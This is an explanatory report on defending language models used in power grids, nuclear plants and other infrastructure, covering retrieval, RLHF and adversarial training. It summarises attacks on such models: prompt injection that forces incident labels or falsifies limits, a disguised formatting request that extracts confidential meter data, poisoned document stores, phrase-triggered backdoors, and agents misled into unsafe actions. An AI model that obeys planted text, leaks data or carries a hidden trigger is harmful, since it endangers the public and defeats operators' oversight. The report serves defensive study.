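# Retrieval-augmented generation, RLHF and adversarial training as defences for language models in critical infrastructure

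## What are language models used for in critical infrastructure, and what can go wrong?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure endangers the public, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and health care. The organisations that run these services have used statistical forecasting and machine learning for many years. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also begun to use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that generate replies to requests in ordinary language. These models can make up facts, and people can manipulate them through the text they receive. Engineers often propose retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial training to counter these weaknesses. How much each technique helps a power company or a hospital depends on where in the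 organisation the model is used, what job it does and who might want to interfere with it.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Infrastructure operators run two kinds of computer system. Office IT handles email, payroll and documents. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, for example by opening a valve or tripping a circuit breaker. A fault in OT can directly injure people or wreck machinery.

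Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort an organisation's systems into levels, from the physical equipment at level 0 to the corporate network at level 5. Nine security agencies from seven countries used the model to map AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for infrastructure operators from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

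| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
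| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including databases of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business processes; combined analysis of OT and IT data |

In a pumping station, for example, a pressure sensor at level 0 sends readings to a controller at level 1, which speeds the pump up or slows it down. An operator watches the pump on a level 2 screen, a level 3 database stores years of readings, and a planner at level 4 schedules repairs using an extract of that database.

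CISA and its partners typically place predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Language models are less suited to the lower levels because control equipment often has to respond within strict time limits, which an AI system may miss. Developers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can get different answers, and it is hard to trace why the model gave a particular one. This is acceptable when a planner is drafting a report but not when a system is controlling a valve.

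The agencies were describing common practice at the end of 2025, and practice is changing. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) described early adopters moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and some operators exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for OT, and gave no count of such projects, so the article is better evidence that this shift is happening than of how common it is. A model can also affect level 0 without operating at level 1. For example, an error in a level 4 summary could lead a planner to take a transformer out of service.

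### What the models do

Operators of critical infrastructure often use language models to look things up. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The plant installed a search and summary tool from the company Atomic Canyon, which a plant official called a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon has since offered a related assistant to every US nuclear station. The assistant uses regulators' guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and its six-month pilot included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

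Control rooms and planning desks also receive more messages than people can handle, and operators want help sorting them. The US energy laboratory NLR gave a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour as one use case for eGridGPT, its assistant for control-room staff, in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). In its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, presented a tool that lets operators ask about alarms in plain English. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that the tool's built-in guardrails eliminate invented answers. It supported this claim with a demonstration but gave no measured error rate.

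In an agent, the language model also chooses actions and carries them out. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, works out a next step, issues a command or calls a tool such as a database or simulator, and records the result in memory before starting again. Errors can build up from one pass to the next, and some actions are irreversible. In EPRI's experimental assistant for grid studies, which follows this pattern, an engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work, and agents then configure batches of simulations and write the report.

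A system at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) combines all of these jobs. CAISO manages most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Companies must ask CAISO before taking a generator or power line out of service. It receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with roughly 3,000 outages active at any time, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the firm that built the system, and was reporting on a 2026 conference panel at which CAISO presented its results. Each night, one agent checks more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and writes a report. Another answers questions from the operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers keep final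 authority.

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, published during the pilot in 2025, describes in more detail how the agents handle a request. They extract key terms from its free-text notes, flag discrepancies, compare it with past outages and pick out the relevant paragraphs from hundreds of PDF procedures. CAISO's chief executive confirmed the pilot and its use of language models in a year-end statement in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025). The claim that the system has since gone into daily production comes from OATI.

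It is hard to tell how common such systems are, and regulators have only begun to ask. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to require utilities to report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system is conventional machine learning or generative AI, which includes language models. Utilities there use AI for inspections, outages and customer service, and regulators' concerns include fabricated output, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The utilities themselves may not have complete information. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read" or why it acted as it did.

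Consider a hypothetical regional grid operator with an assistant like the Californian one, called the outage assistant here. It processes requests from outside companies, including their free-text notes. It retrieves texts from a document store, which holds operating procedures, equipment manuals and records of earlier outages. It also has tools to query a model of the network, simulate power flows and enter a draft recommendation in the outage system. A human reviewer then approves or rejects the request.

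### Honest error

Some failures happen without an attacker. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or has no support in the sources. A reviewer might ask the outage assistant how much current a line may carry while a neighbouring line is out of service, and get a plausible figure that appears in no procedure. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that language models invent categories of grid data and may return a query in the wrong language. Misread jargon does similar damage. A Californian grid operator uses "COI" to mean the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link, but a general-purpose chatbot may take it to mean a certificate of insurance.

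A model's knowledge can also be out of date. If a utility changes a limit after the model's training ends, the model can keep giving the old one. A reviewer who remembers the old limit may not notice the error.

A wrong answer can cause physical harm when a person relies on it. When a power line goes out of service, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. If the reviewer approves an outage based on a wrong limit, the next fault, such as a lightning strike, can overload those lines and spread the failure. CISA and its partners list unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts among the results of false information, and advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. They also warn that a false alarm can stop equipment needlessly and distract operators from a real fault.

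### A malicious user

Here the attacker has a login, and may be a dissatisfied employee, a contractor or a criminal with a stolen password. They control only the text they type, which they can reword as often as the system allows. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For instance, the user might get the outage assistant to explain how to defeat a protective device.

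Confidential data is probably the more valuable target. CISA and its partners point out that network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years, and an assistant that searches all of them makes them easy to find. If the assistant can retrieve files that the user has no right to see, an ordinary question may be enough to steal their contents without a jailbreak.

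The theft can prepare an attack that causes damage, even though it breaks nothing itself. Lee reports that several state-backed and criminal groups have been copying configuration files and alarm data from industrial networks to learn how to disrupt the processes those networks control. One of these groups spent months mapping control systems across US infrastructure. Insiders are also a threat. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) describes how a former employee of a Kansas water company gained remote control of its systems in 2019 and tampered with the treatment of drinking water. No language model was involved, but an assistant with tools would give such a person another way in, since a user who can steer the model may also be able to control whatever it can operate.

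### Malicious content

An attacker without a login can still reach the model through the material it processes. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in something the model reads, such as a document or web page, and the user is then a victim rather than the attacker. The attack can work because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and nothing in the text itself guarantees that the model will treat a sentence in a document as information rather than a command.

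The obvious place for an attacker to plant text for the outage assistant is the free-text field of a request, which outside companies fill in. An email attachment or a supplier's manual would also work. The planted text could lead the assistant to mark a risky outage as routine, leave a conflict out of the nightly report or misuse one of its tools.

The attacker can also put false or malicious material into training data, preference data or a document store, which is called poisoning. A forged procedure with one wrong limit is enough, even if it contains no instructions to the assistant, because the assistant will retrieve it, repeat the wrong limit accurately and cite the forgery, so the answer looks well supported to the reviewer. The possible damage ranges from one bad approval to the compromise of connected systems, depending on what the assistant's tools can reach.

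### Corrupted training or preference data

The last attacker acts before the utility starts using the model. This could be someone who publishes text that a developer later collects, a supplier who adapts a model for the industry, or a worker paid to compare answers. Such comparisons make up preference data, the record of which answers people liked better. If a company also trains on its users' ratings, those users can influence the preference data too.

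A utility's own records may be a source of risk. According to Latitude Media, OATI adapted the models behind the Californian assistant with historical outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. A falsified outage record in such a system could affect the model itself as well as appear in its search results. CISA and its partners ask operators to guard their data against deliberate and accidental poisoning.

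An attacker who corrupts a model's training needs no access to the running system. The effect lasts because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and cleaning the document store does not change them back. A corrupted outage assistant might underestimate the risk of outages at one substation, or behave normally until a request contains a particular phrase. Staff who test it on ordinary cases would see nothing wrong, and its bad advice could affect many approvals before anyone connected them.

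### What each defence changes

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them.

RLHF changes which answers the model tends to give. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind those people prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests.

In adversarial training, the developer collects or generates attacks, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, and trains the model to resist them.

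## What happens when language models doing infrastructure work are attacked?

The outage assistant reads notes written by outside companies, and many systems that sort alarms, complaints or incident reports also take in outside text. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024, revised 2025), Li, Yang and Sun tested whether a short addition to such a text can change what the model reports. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers had trained all five with RLHF or a related method, and the researchers added no further defence.

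### Forcing the label on an incident report

The models had to decide whether a short message from public news sources described an incident at a renewable-energy facility, such as a turbine blade falling on a worker. The researchers used 423 labelled messages and gave every model the same brief instruction to answer yes or no. Without an attack, the models were right about 89 to 94% of the time. A classifier that other researchers had built for this task scored 88.5%.

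The researchers then simulated an outside attacker who can alter a message before it reaches the model and knows roughly what the system is for, but never sees the model's output. They added a short text to the end of each message, presenting it as an exception to the normal rules. The text had three versions, which instructed the model to answer "no", to answer "yes", or to reverse its own judgement. They tried each version once per message.

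| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, forced "no" | Accuracy, forced "yes" | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 52.2% | 48.9% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.1% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.8% | 52.2% | 48.0% | 35.0% |

The attack forced all five models to answer "no" to every message, so they all had the same accuracy. About 221 of the 423 messages did not describe an incident, so "no" was correct 52.2% of the time. The models missed all of the other 202 or so, which described real incidents, so recall, the share of real incidents that a system finds, fell from between 84% and 93% to zero. Before the attack, GPT-4 had found about 188 of the 202.

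The model had stopped reporting incidents altogether, but a manager who saw only its 52% accuracy might think it was guessing. Accuracy would be even more misleading in a real stream of messages, where incidents are rarer than in this dataset. If one message in a hundred described an incident, a model that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate.

The forced "yes" had the opposite effect, making the models flag all the real incidents and almost all the irrelevant messages. Gemini 2.0 resisted best, but rejected only about 49 of the 221 irrelevant messages. Staff would have to read nearly everything themselves.

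Trying to make GPT-4 reverse its answers worked less well. Flipping every answer would have cut its accuracy to about 6%, but accuracy fell only to 43.4%. Judging by its other scores, it called every irrelevant message an incident but still recognised about 184 of the real incidents. Dictating an answer was apparently easier than making the model work out the right answer and then give the wrong one.

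### Extracting data from a control-centre assistant

The second experiment concerned a malicious user. Li and colleagues set up the same five models as assistants in a control centre and put a table of smart-meter data for individual utilities in each model's instructions. The assistant was supposed to answer questions with summary statistics without revealing individual rows. Public US government statistics stood in for confidential records.

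The researchers first asked five models directly for all the data. They ran 100 tests on each model, with different data each time, and every model refused every time. They then repeated the tests with the same data but disguised the request as a formatting task about the assistant's own set-up. All five models disclosed all the data in all 100 tests.

The refusals in the first round would have looked reassuring in an acceptance test, but they showed only that the models recognised an obvious request. The 100 successful attacks do not show that any clever rewording would work, because the tests varied the data, though an attacker needs only one that does. The design made the theft possible because it gave the model rows that the user had no right to see and relied only on the model's behaviour to protect them.

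Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on current models, so the results show only how models from 2022 to 2024 behaved. Newer evidence comes from different tasks.

### False facts in work orders and medical advice

Planted text can also change a fact inside an otherwise normal document. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce industrial paperwork, including maintenance work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. They added malicious instructions to the source document or to the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded.

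The attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet (the paper gives the version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another). Claude Sonnet almost always ignored planted instructions to abandon its task, leave information out or leak data, but it followed instructions to replace a true value with a false one 45% of the time. This kind of attack worked every time on GPT-4o, and in 97% of the maintenance trials across all five models.

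Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification succeeds because it looks like ordinary work. Real technicians do write that an earlier reading was wrong and should be corrected. If the outage assistant reads a note saying that a line's limit has changed, it may not be able to tell from the wording alone whether the note is forged or a genuine update. The study used synthetic documents and no dedicated defence. The researchers scored the attacks by searching the output for telltale text, and did not check whether the models did the job correctly when they were not under attack.

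Fabricated evidence had a similar effect in medicine. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three lightweight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They altered the patient's message on its way to the model, adding either persuasive context or invented studies and guidelines. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

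They also tried to get three stronger models to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. The models had only their built-in safeguards. The attack worked in all five runs on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs of one scenario are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that the flagship models of October 2025 could fail on a well-known danger. The attack required malicious code in the patient's browser, which gave the attacker more power than someone who writes a note in a form.

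### Agents, with defences on and off

An attacker may be able to make an agent take an action as well as give a wrong answer. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated communications networks. In each attack, an agent read a ticket, log or chat message containing planted text and chose one tool. The text was meant to make the agent change a device's configuration or expose the network's layout. The researchers ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, for 240 cases in total.

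Without defences, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of cases. Blunt commands worked 67.5% of the time, while more plausible texts, such as a fake approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a vendor, worked 97.5% of the time. A warning in the prompt cut the overall rate of unsafe actions to 25.6%, and marking the outside text as untrusted cut it to 18.3%. Having the same model judge the proposed action in a second call, without seeing the planted text, cut it to 10%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With the outside text marked as untrusted, Llama took an unsafe action in about 1% of cases and Qwen in 49%.

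The researchers also tried controls outside the model. When they blocked the configuration tool completely, 5% of attacks still succeeded, because the agent could expose the network's layout without it, and no legitimate changes could be made. A program that checked each proposed change against the official approval records blocked all 240 attacks and allowed every legitimate change. This perfect result is largely due to the set-up, because the attacker could fake an approval in a chat message but could not alter the records.

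A defence can also make things worse. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had five AI agents run a simulated nuclear control room while an attacker posed as a manager, regulator, supplier or compromised assistant. The attacker could send up to ten messages, adjusting each one after seeing a summary of the last one's effect. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost a critical safety function, so the result did not depend on interpreting what the agents said.

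Attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions when GPT-5.4-mini played every member of the team and in 37.5% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Half of the sessions had ten extra guardrails, including checks on who sent a message and a rule that a second person must approve important actions. The guardrails reduced the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%. The researchers suspect that the guardrails caught clearly structured requests for action but missed harmful decisions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in ordinary prose.

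They also tested a safety adviser, another agent running on the same model as the rest of the team. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding the adviser lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku. The Claude adviser often approved requests from impostors that the GPT adviser vetoed. Each figure comes from 72 sessions with a single random seed, so the exact values are uncertain.

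The researchers then replayed 149 recorded attacks, word for word, against four models. The success rates were much lower, between 8.7% and 12.1%, and Claude Haiku now did best. The rates may have fallen partly because recorded attacks cannot adapt to what the new target does, but the replay also used a different selection of sessions. No attack succeeded against all four models, although 50 succeeded against at least one. An operator who tests a model only against attacks that worked on another model could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

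The most recent test gives the most encouraging result. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to decide whether groups of solar plants on a simulated local grid could export more power. Too much export pushes the voltage above its safe limit. In one condition, an attacker falsified the plants' readings so that the voltage seemed lower than it was. Of the requests in this condition, 29 were unsafe, and a simple script that trusted the resulting voltage estimate approved all of them.

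The Claude models caused no violations. They usually checked the estimate against independent customer meters, noticed that the voltage was higher than it should have been, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. Xia then added a note from the company managing the solar plants that said no verification was needed. Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none.

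An external check that used the independent meters blocked all three of these approvals, and writing the checking rules into the prompt also prevented them. However, the written rules did not reliably help with an accidental error in the grid records, which listed a solar plant on the wrong electrical phase. With the rules, violations out of 23 unsafe requests fell from four to one for Haiku, but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from zero to two for Opus. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. The models' caution also led them to withhold safe power. Without the rules or the external check, they released only 68 to 76% of the power requested in cases where all of it was safe.

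These low rates are not directly comparable with the near-total failures in the smart-grid study, because Xia's agents had a trustworthy second source of information and tools to consult it, while Li and colleagues' models had only the altered message. The note was also fixed in advance, and nobody refined it against the models.

### How much of the evidence comes from infrastructure

Few experiments of this kind exist, and all of those above took place in simulations. They cover electricity, nuclear power, communications networks, industrial maintenance and medicine, but not water. Some used real data, such as the news messages in the smart-grid study, but none attacked a system that a utility or hospital was running. The experiments are good evidence that these attacks can work on infrastructure tasks, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often the attacks would work against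 a particular operator.

Some figures in this field do not measure language models. In *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), 84% of the actions proposed under attack were unsafe, but the proposals came from a random program that Rafy had set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. This was a reasonable way to test the paper's safety check, but the figure does not show how often attackers can manipulate a grid agent.

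The larger gap is that none of the experiments compared the same model with and without retrieval, or before and after adversarial training or preference training such as RLHF. Three of them switched defences on and off, but those defences were prompts, guardrails and external checks. When Claude Sonnet resists an attack that succeeds against Qwen2.5-7B, the cause could be differences in safety training, size or general ability. Most evidence about what each technique contributes therefore has to come from tests outside infrastructure.

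Al-Refai and colleagues found that all four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems and communications networks, lack standard trust evaluations. Better tests may be coming. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

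## What does retrieval-augmented generation fix, and how reliably?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) mainly reduces accidental errors, and only if the software finds the right text and the model uses it properly.

### From question to answer

Suppose a reviewer asks the outage assistant, "How much current may line 7 carry while line 8 is out for maintenance?" Software has to prepare the document store before the assistant can answer. The software first splits each document into passages, because the relevant sentence would be harder to find in a whole manual, which would also take more computation to process. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a Canadian electricity company, used passages of 500 to 800 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first version of its search system for regulatory filings.

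Where the software splits a document matters because if a limit ends up in one passage and its condition in the next, the model may see only the limit. In *GridCodex*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) split grid codes, the technical rules for connecting to and running a power grid, only at the lowest-level section headings, so that each clause stayed whole.

The software then indexes the passages, by keyword, by meaning or both. BM25, a standard keyword formula, scores a passage by adding up a value for each word of the question that appears in it. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and a correction for length stops long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is good at finding exact names such as "line 7", but it can miss a passage that says "circuit" instead of "line".

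Searching by meaning requires a separate model that turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software embeds the question too and compares the lists, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Embeddings can match "circuit" with "line", but they are poor at distinguishing passages that differ only in a number or date.

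Many systems therefore combine embedding and keyword scores. De Costa and colleagues use the formula *S* = α × (embedding score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score), where α sets the weight of each part. The table applies this formula to the reviewer's question with α = 0.5. The scores are invented, and the keyword scores are scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Passage | Embedding score | Keyword score | Combined |
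|---|---|---|---|
| A. Line limits, 2026 revision: 800 amperes on line 7 while line 8 is out | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B. Line limits, 2021 revision: 950 amperes on line 7 while line 8 is out | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| C. Record of a 2024 outage on line 8, when line 7 carried 870 amperes | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| D. Inspection instructions for line 7 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| E. Visitor rules for the substation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

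The software retrieves the *k* passages with the highest scores. With *k* = 3, these are A, B and C. Some systems then rerank them with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together.

Finally, the language model writes the answer. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) describes this step in notation that simplifies slightly to *r* = *G*(instruction, documents, *q*), where *q* is the question, the documents are the top *k* passages, *G* is the language model and *r* is its response. The instruction might tell the model to use only the documents. Retrieval changes the model's input but not its weights.

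The correct response is 800 amperes, with a citation to passage A. But the model also receives a passage that gives the old limit of 950 amperes in almost the same words. The two passages score within 0.01 of each other because the scores don't measure which revision is in force.

### What retrieval adds

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists hallucination, outdated knowledge and unexplained answers as the problems RAG is meant to solve. Infrastructure operators face all three. Much of the information they need is also private, so a general-purpose model was probably not trained on details such as the limit for a particular line. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives operating procedures, market rules and equipment manuals as examples of information that models do not reliably store.

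With RAG, the operator can make these documents available without training a model on them, and can update the assistant by replacing a file. De Costa and colleagues prefer RAG to further training because new filings and amendments would keep making what a model learned in training out of date.

Retrieval can improve answers substantially when the facts have changed since training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' training ended. Without retrieval, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.08 to 0.11 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law, and ChatGPT 5.1 scored 0.18 to 0.21. With retrieval from a curated collection of laws, scores on all measures rose to between 0.78 and 0.88. With web search, they reached only 0.25 to 0.67, so the choice of source matters as well as access to recent text.

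RAG also makes answers easier to trace, because the assistant can link to the passage it used. OPG tested this in a system that helps engineers find maintenance, purchasing and inventory information. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) compared the system with searching by hand. The median time per task fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, and the share of relevant items among the top five results rose from 56% to 72%. Only nine people took part in the timed tasks.

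In aviation, *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, 2026) describes a system that retrieves whole pages of the Cessna 172 maintenance manual, including diagrams. It achieved 93.4% recall within the top five pages on artificially generated questions. Its answers had an average similarity in meaning of 87.2% to the reference answers. Similarity is a weak test for maintenance work, because an answer with the wrong torque value can be worded almost exactly like the right one.

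### Why this does not stop an attacker

The retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, without checking who wrote them or whether they are true. RAG corrects outdated knowledge because the model tends to follow the retrieved documents over what it learned in training. For the same reason, a forged operating limit in the document store can replace the correct one in the model's answer.

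RAG gives a malicious user more data to steal, unless the software checks the user's permissions before it searches. It does not undo tampering with a model's training, and retrieving even harmless documents can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### How often the answers are still wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools have made some of the strongest claims for RAG, including that it eliminates hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions in spring 2024. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

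Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three legal research tools use retrieval, and they hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without it. The test questions were deliberately hard and the products have changed since, so these are not current error rates.

In OPG's 2026 pilot, reviewers accepted the sources for 80% of the assistant's answers, compared with 62% for manual search. Each figure comes from only 20 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

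### The right passage is not retrieved

Retrieval can fail badly on technical documents. Shi and colleagues at Huawei tested their system on 148 questions about grid codes from four jurisdictions. They compared a model without retrieval, the same kind of model with plain RAG, and a version that refined each question before searching. The score for answer quality runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The last two columns give the share of questions for which the top 30 passages contained the necessary information.

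| Grid code | Quality, no retrieval | Quality, plain RAG | Quality, refined RAG | Information found, plain | Information found, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 18% | 100% |
| Netherlands | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 10% | 92% |
| European Union | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 10% | 91% |
| Bangladesh | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0% | 90% |

Plain RAG missed the necessary information for more than four out of five questions. For Hong Kong and the Netherlands, it gave worse answers than the model without documents. The researchers blame differences in language and ambiguous technical terms. Their refined version looks up the terms in a glossary, adds the definitions to the question and translates it into English before searching. Retrieval improved markedly, but the quality scores are less certain because the model that wrote the answers also graded them.

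Magesh and colleagues found that poor retrieval contributed to 20% to 47% of the legal tools' hallucinated answers, depending on the product.

Reranking can move the right passage up the list of candidates, but it can't recover one that the first search missed. Raising *k* may bring that passage in, but it also adds cost and irrelevant text. In later versions of OPG's regulatory system, the model can search several times, rewording the query and usually fetching five passages at a time, and can open a whole document if the passages point to it. All six logged runs on regulatory filings succeeded, but De Costa and colleagues did not compare the versions on the same questions. The median task took about a minute and a half, which may be acceptable for a planner but not for an operator handling an emergency.

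### The passage is out of date

A document store that keeps old revisions can easily return the wrong one. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested plain RAG on 869 questions about software documentation that exists in many versions. Plain RAG answered 34% to 58% of them correctly, depending on the model, and only 21% to 26% of a similar set of questions about amended British laws. For a question about version 2.0 of one software library, the search ranked that version's page last of seven because the pages for later versions contained more information about the feature.

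An outdated document can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. The outdated documents came from genuine sources, and despite the title, no attacker was involved. The researchers gave each model one outdated document per question and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. GPT-5.5 changed to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions.

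The usual RAG instruction, to follow the retrieved document, makes this worse. When the prompt included the outdated document without that instruction, a Qwen model dropped 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model 30%. Adding the instruction raised the figures to 75% and 66%. An operator who uses the instruction to stop the assistant from inventing limits therefore also makes it more likely to repeat an outdated one.

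The most effective remedy is to label every passage with its document and version, and to search only the version that applies. In Stuhlmann and colleagues' software test, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 40.5% to 85.5%. Their full system, which also stores a list of the changes between versions, reached 94.4% on that test but only 68% to 75% on the British laws. In the line 7 example, a filter for procedures in force today would remove passage B before it reached the model.

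Old versions of a document sometimes need to be kept, since someone investigating an accident needs the procedure that applied on the day. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law at particular dates. The models answered 2.7% correctly with only the current law in the store, and 98.3% with all versions and a search that took account of the date. The questions were selected because the current text could not answer them, so the low figure measures accuracy when the right version is missing, not how often it is missing in ordinary use.

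All of this depends on accurate labels, and a publication date is not enough because a new limit may not apply until next month and a temporary one may already have expired. When Ahmed and colleagues reranked passages to favour recent ones, wrong answers fell by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and incorrect dates could push the old document to the top. Adding a sentence that stated exactly when the old guidance stopped applying worked much better. With it, a large Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one at the right time in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in 47. Smaller models improved less.

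Someone also has to keep the labels and documents current. Mercier and colleagues saw outdated procedures cause failures in OPG's pilot. Before releasing updates to users, OPG now loads them into a test copy and runs a fixed set of questions on it.

### Irrelevant passages mislead the model

Some retrieved passages are about the right subject but don't answer the question. Passage C records that line 7 carried 870 amperes during an earlier outage, and a model could mistake this for the limit.

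In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading such passages are. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to abstain if the passage did not contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway.

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results distracted the model more than those further down. Reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top positions more distracting on average, probably because an irrelevant passage that passes a stricter filter looks more like a real answer. Reranking can therefore improve the results overall while making the remaining irrelevant passages harder for the model to detect.

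There is no good figure for how often this happens in infrastructure. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) found that retrieval improved answers to general-knowledge questions on average, but made them worse for more than 30% of the questions in one of three datasets. They used a fairly small model and keyword search, and distraction may not have caused every worse answer. They got better results by using retrieval only when they predicted it would help. Selective retrieval is of limited use to the outage assistant, which can't answer questions about a private limit from its own knowledge.

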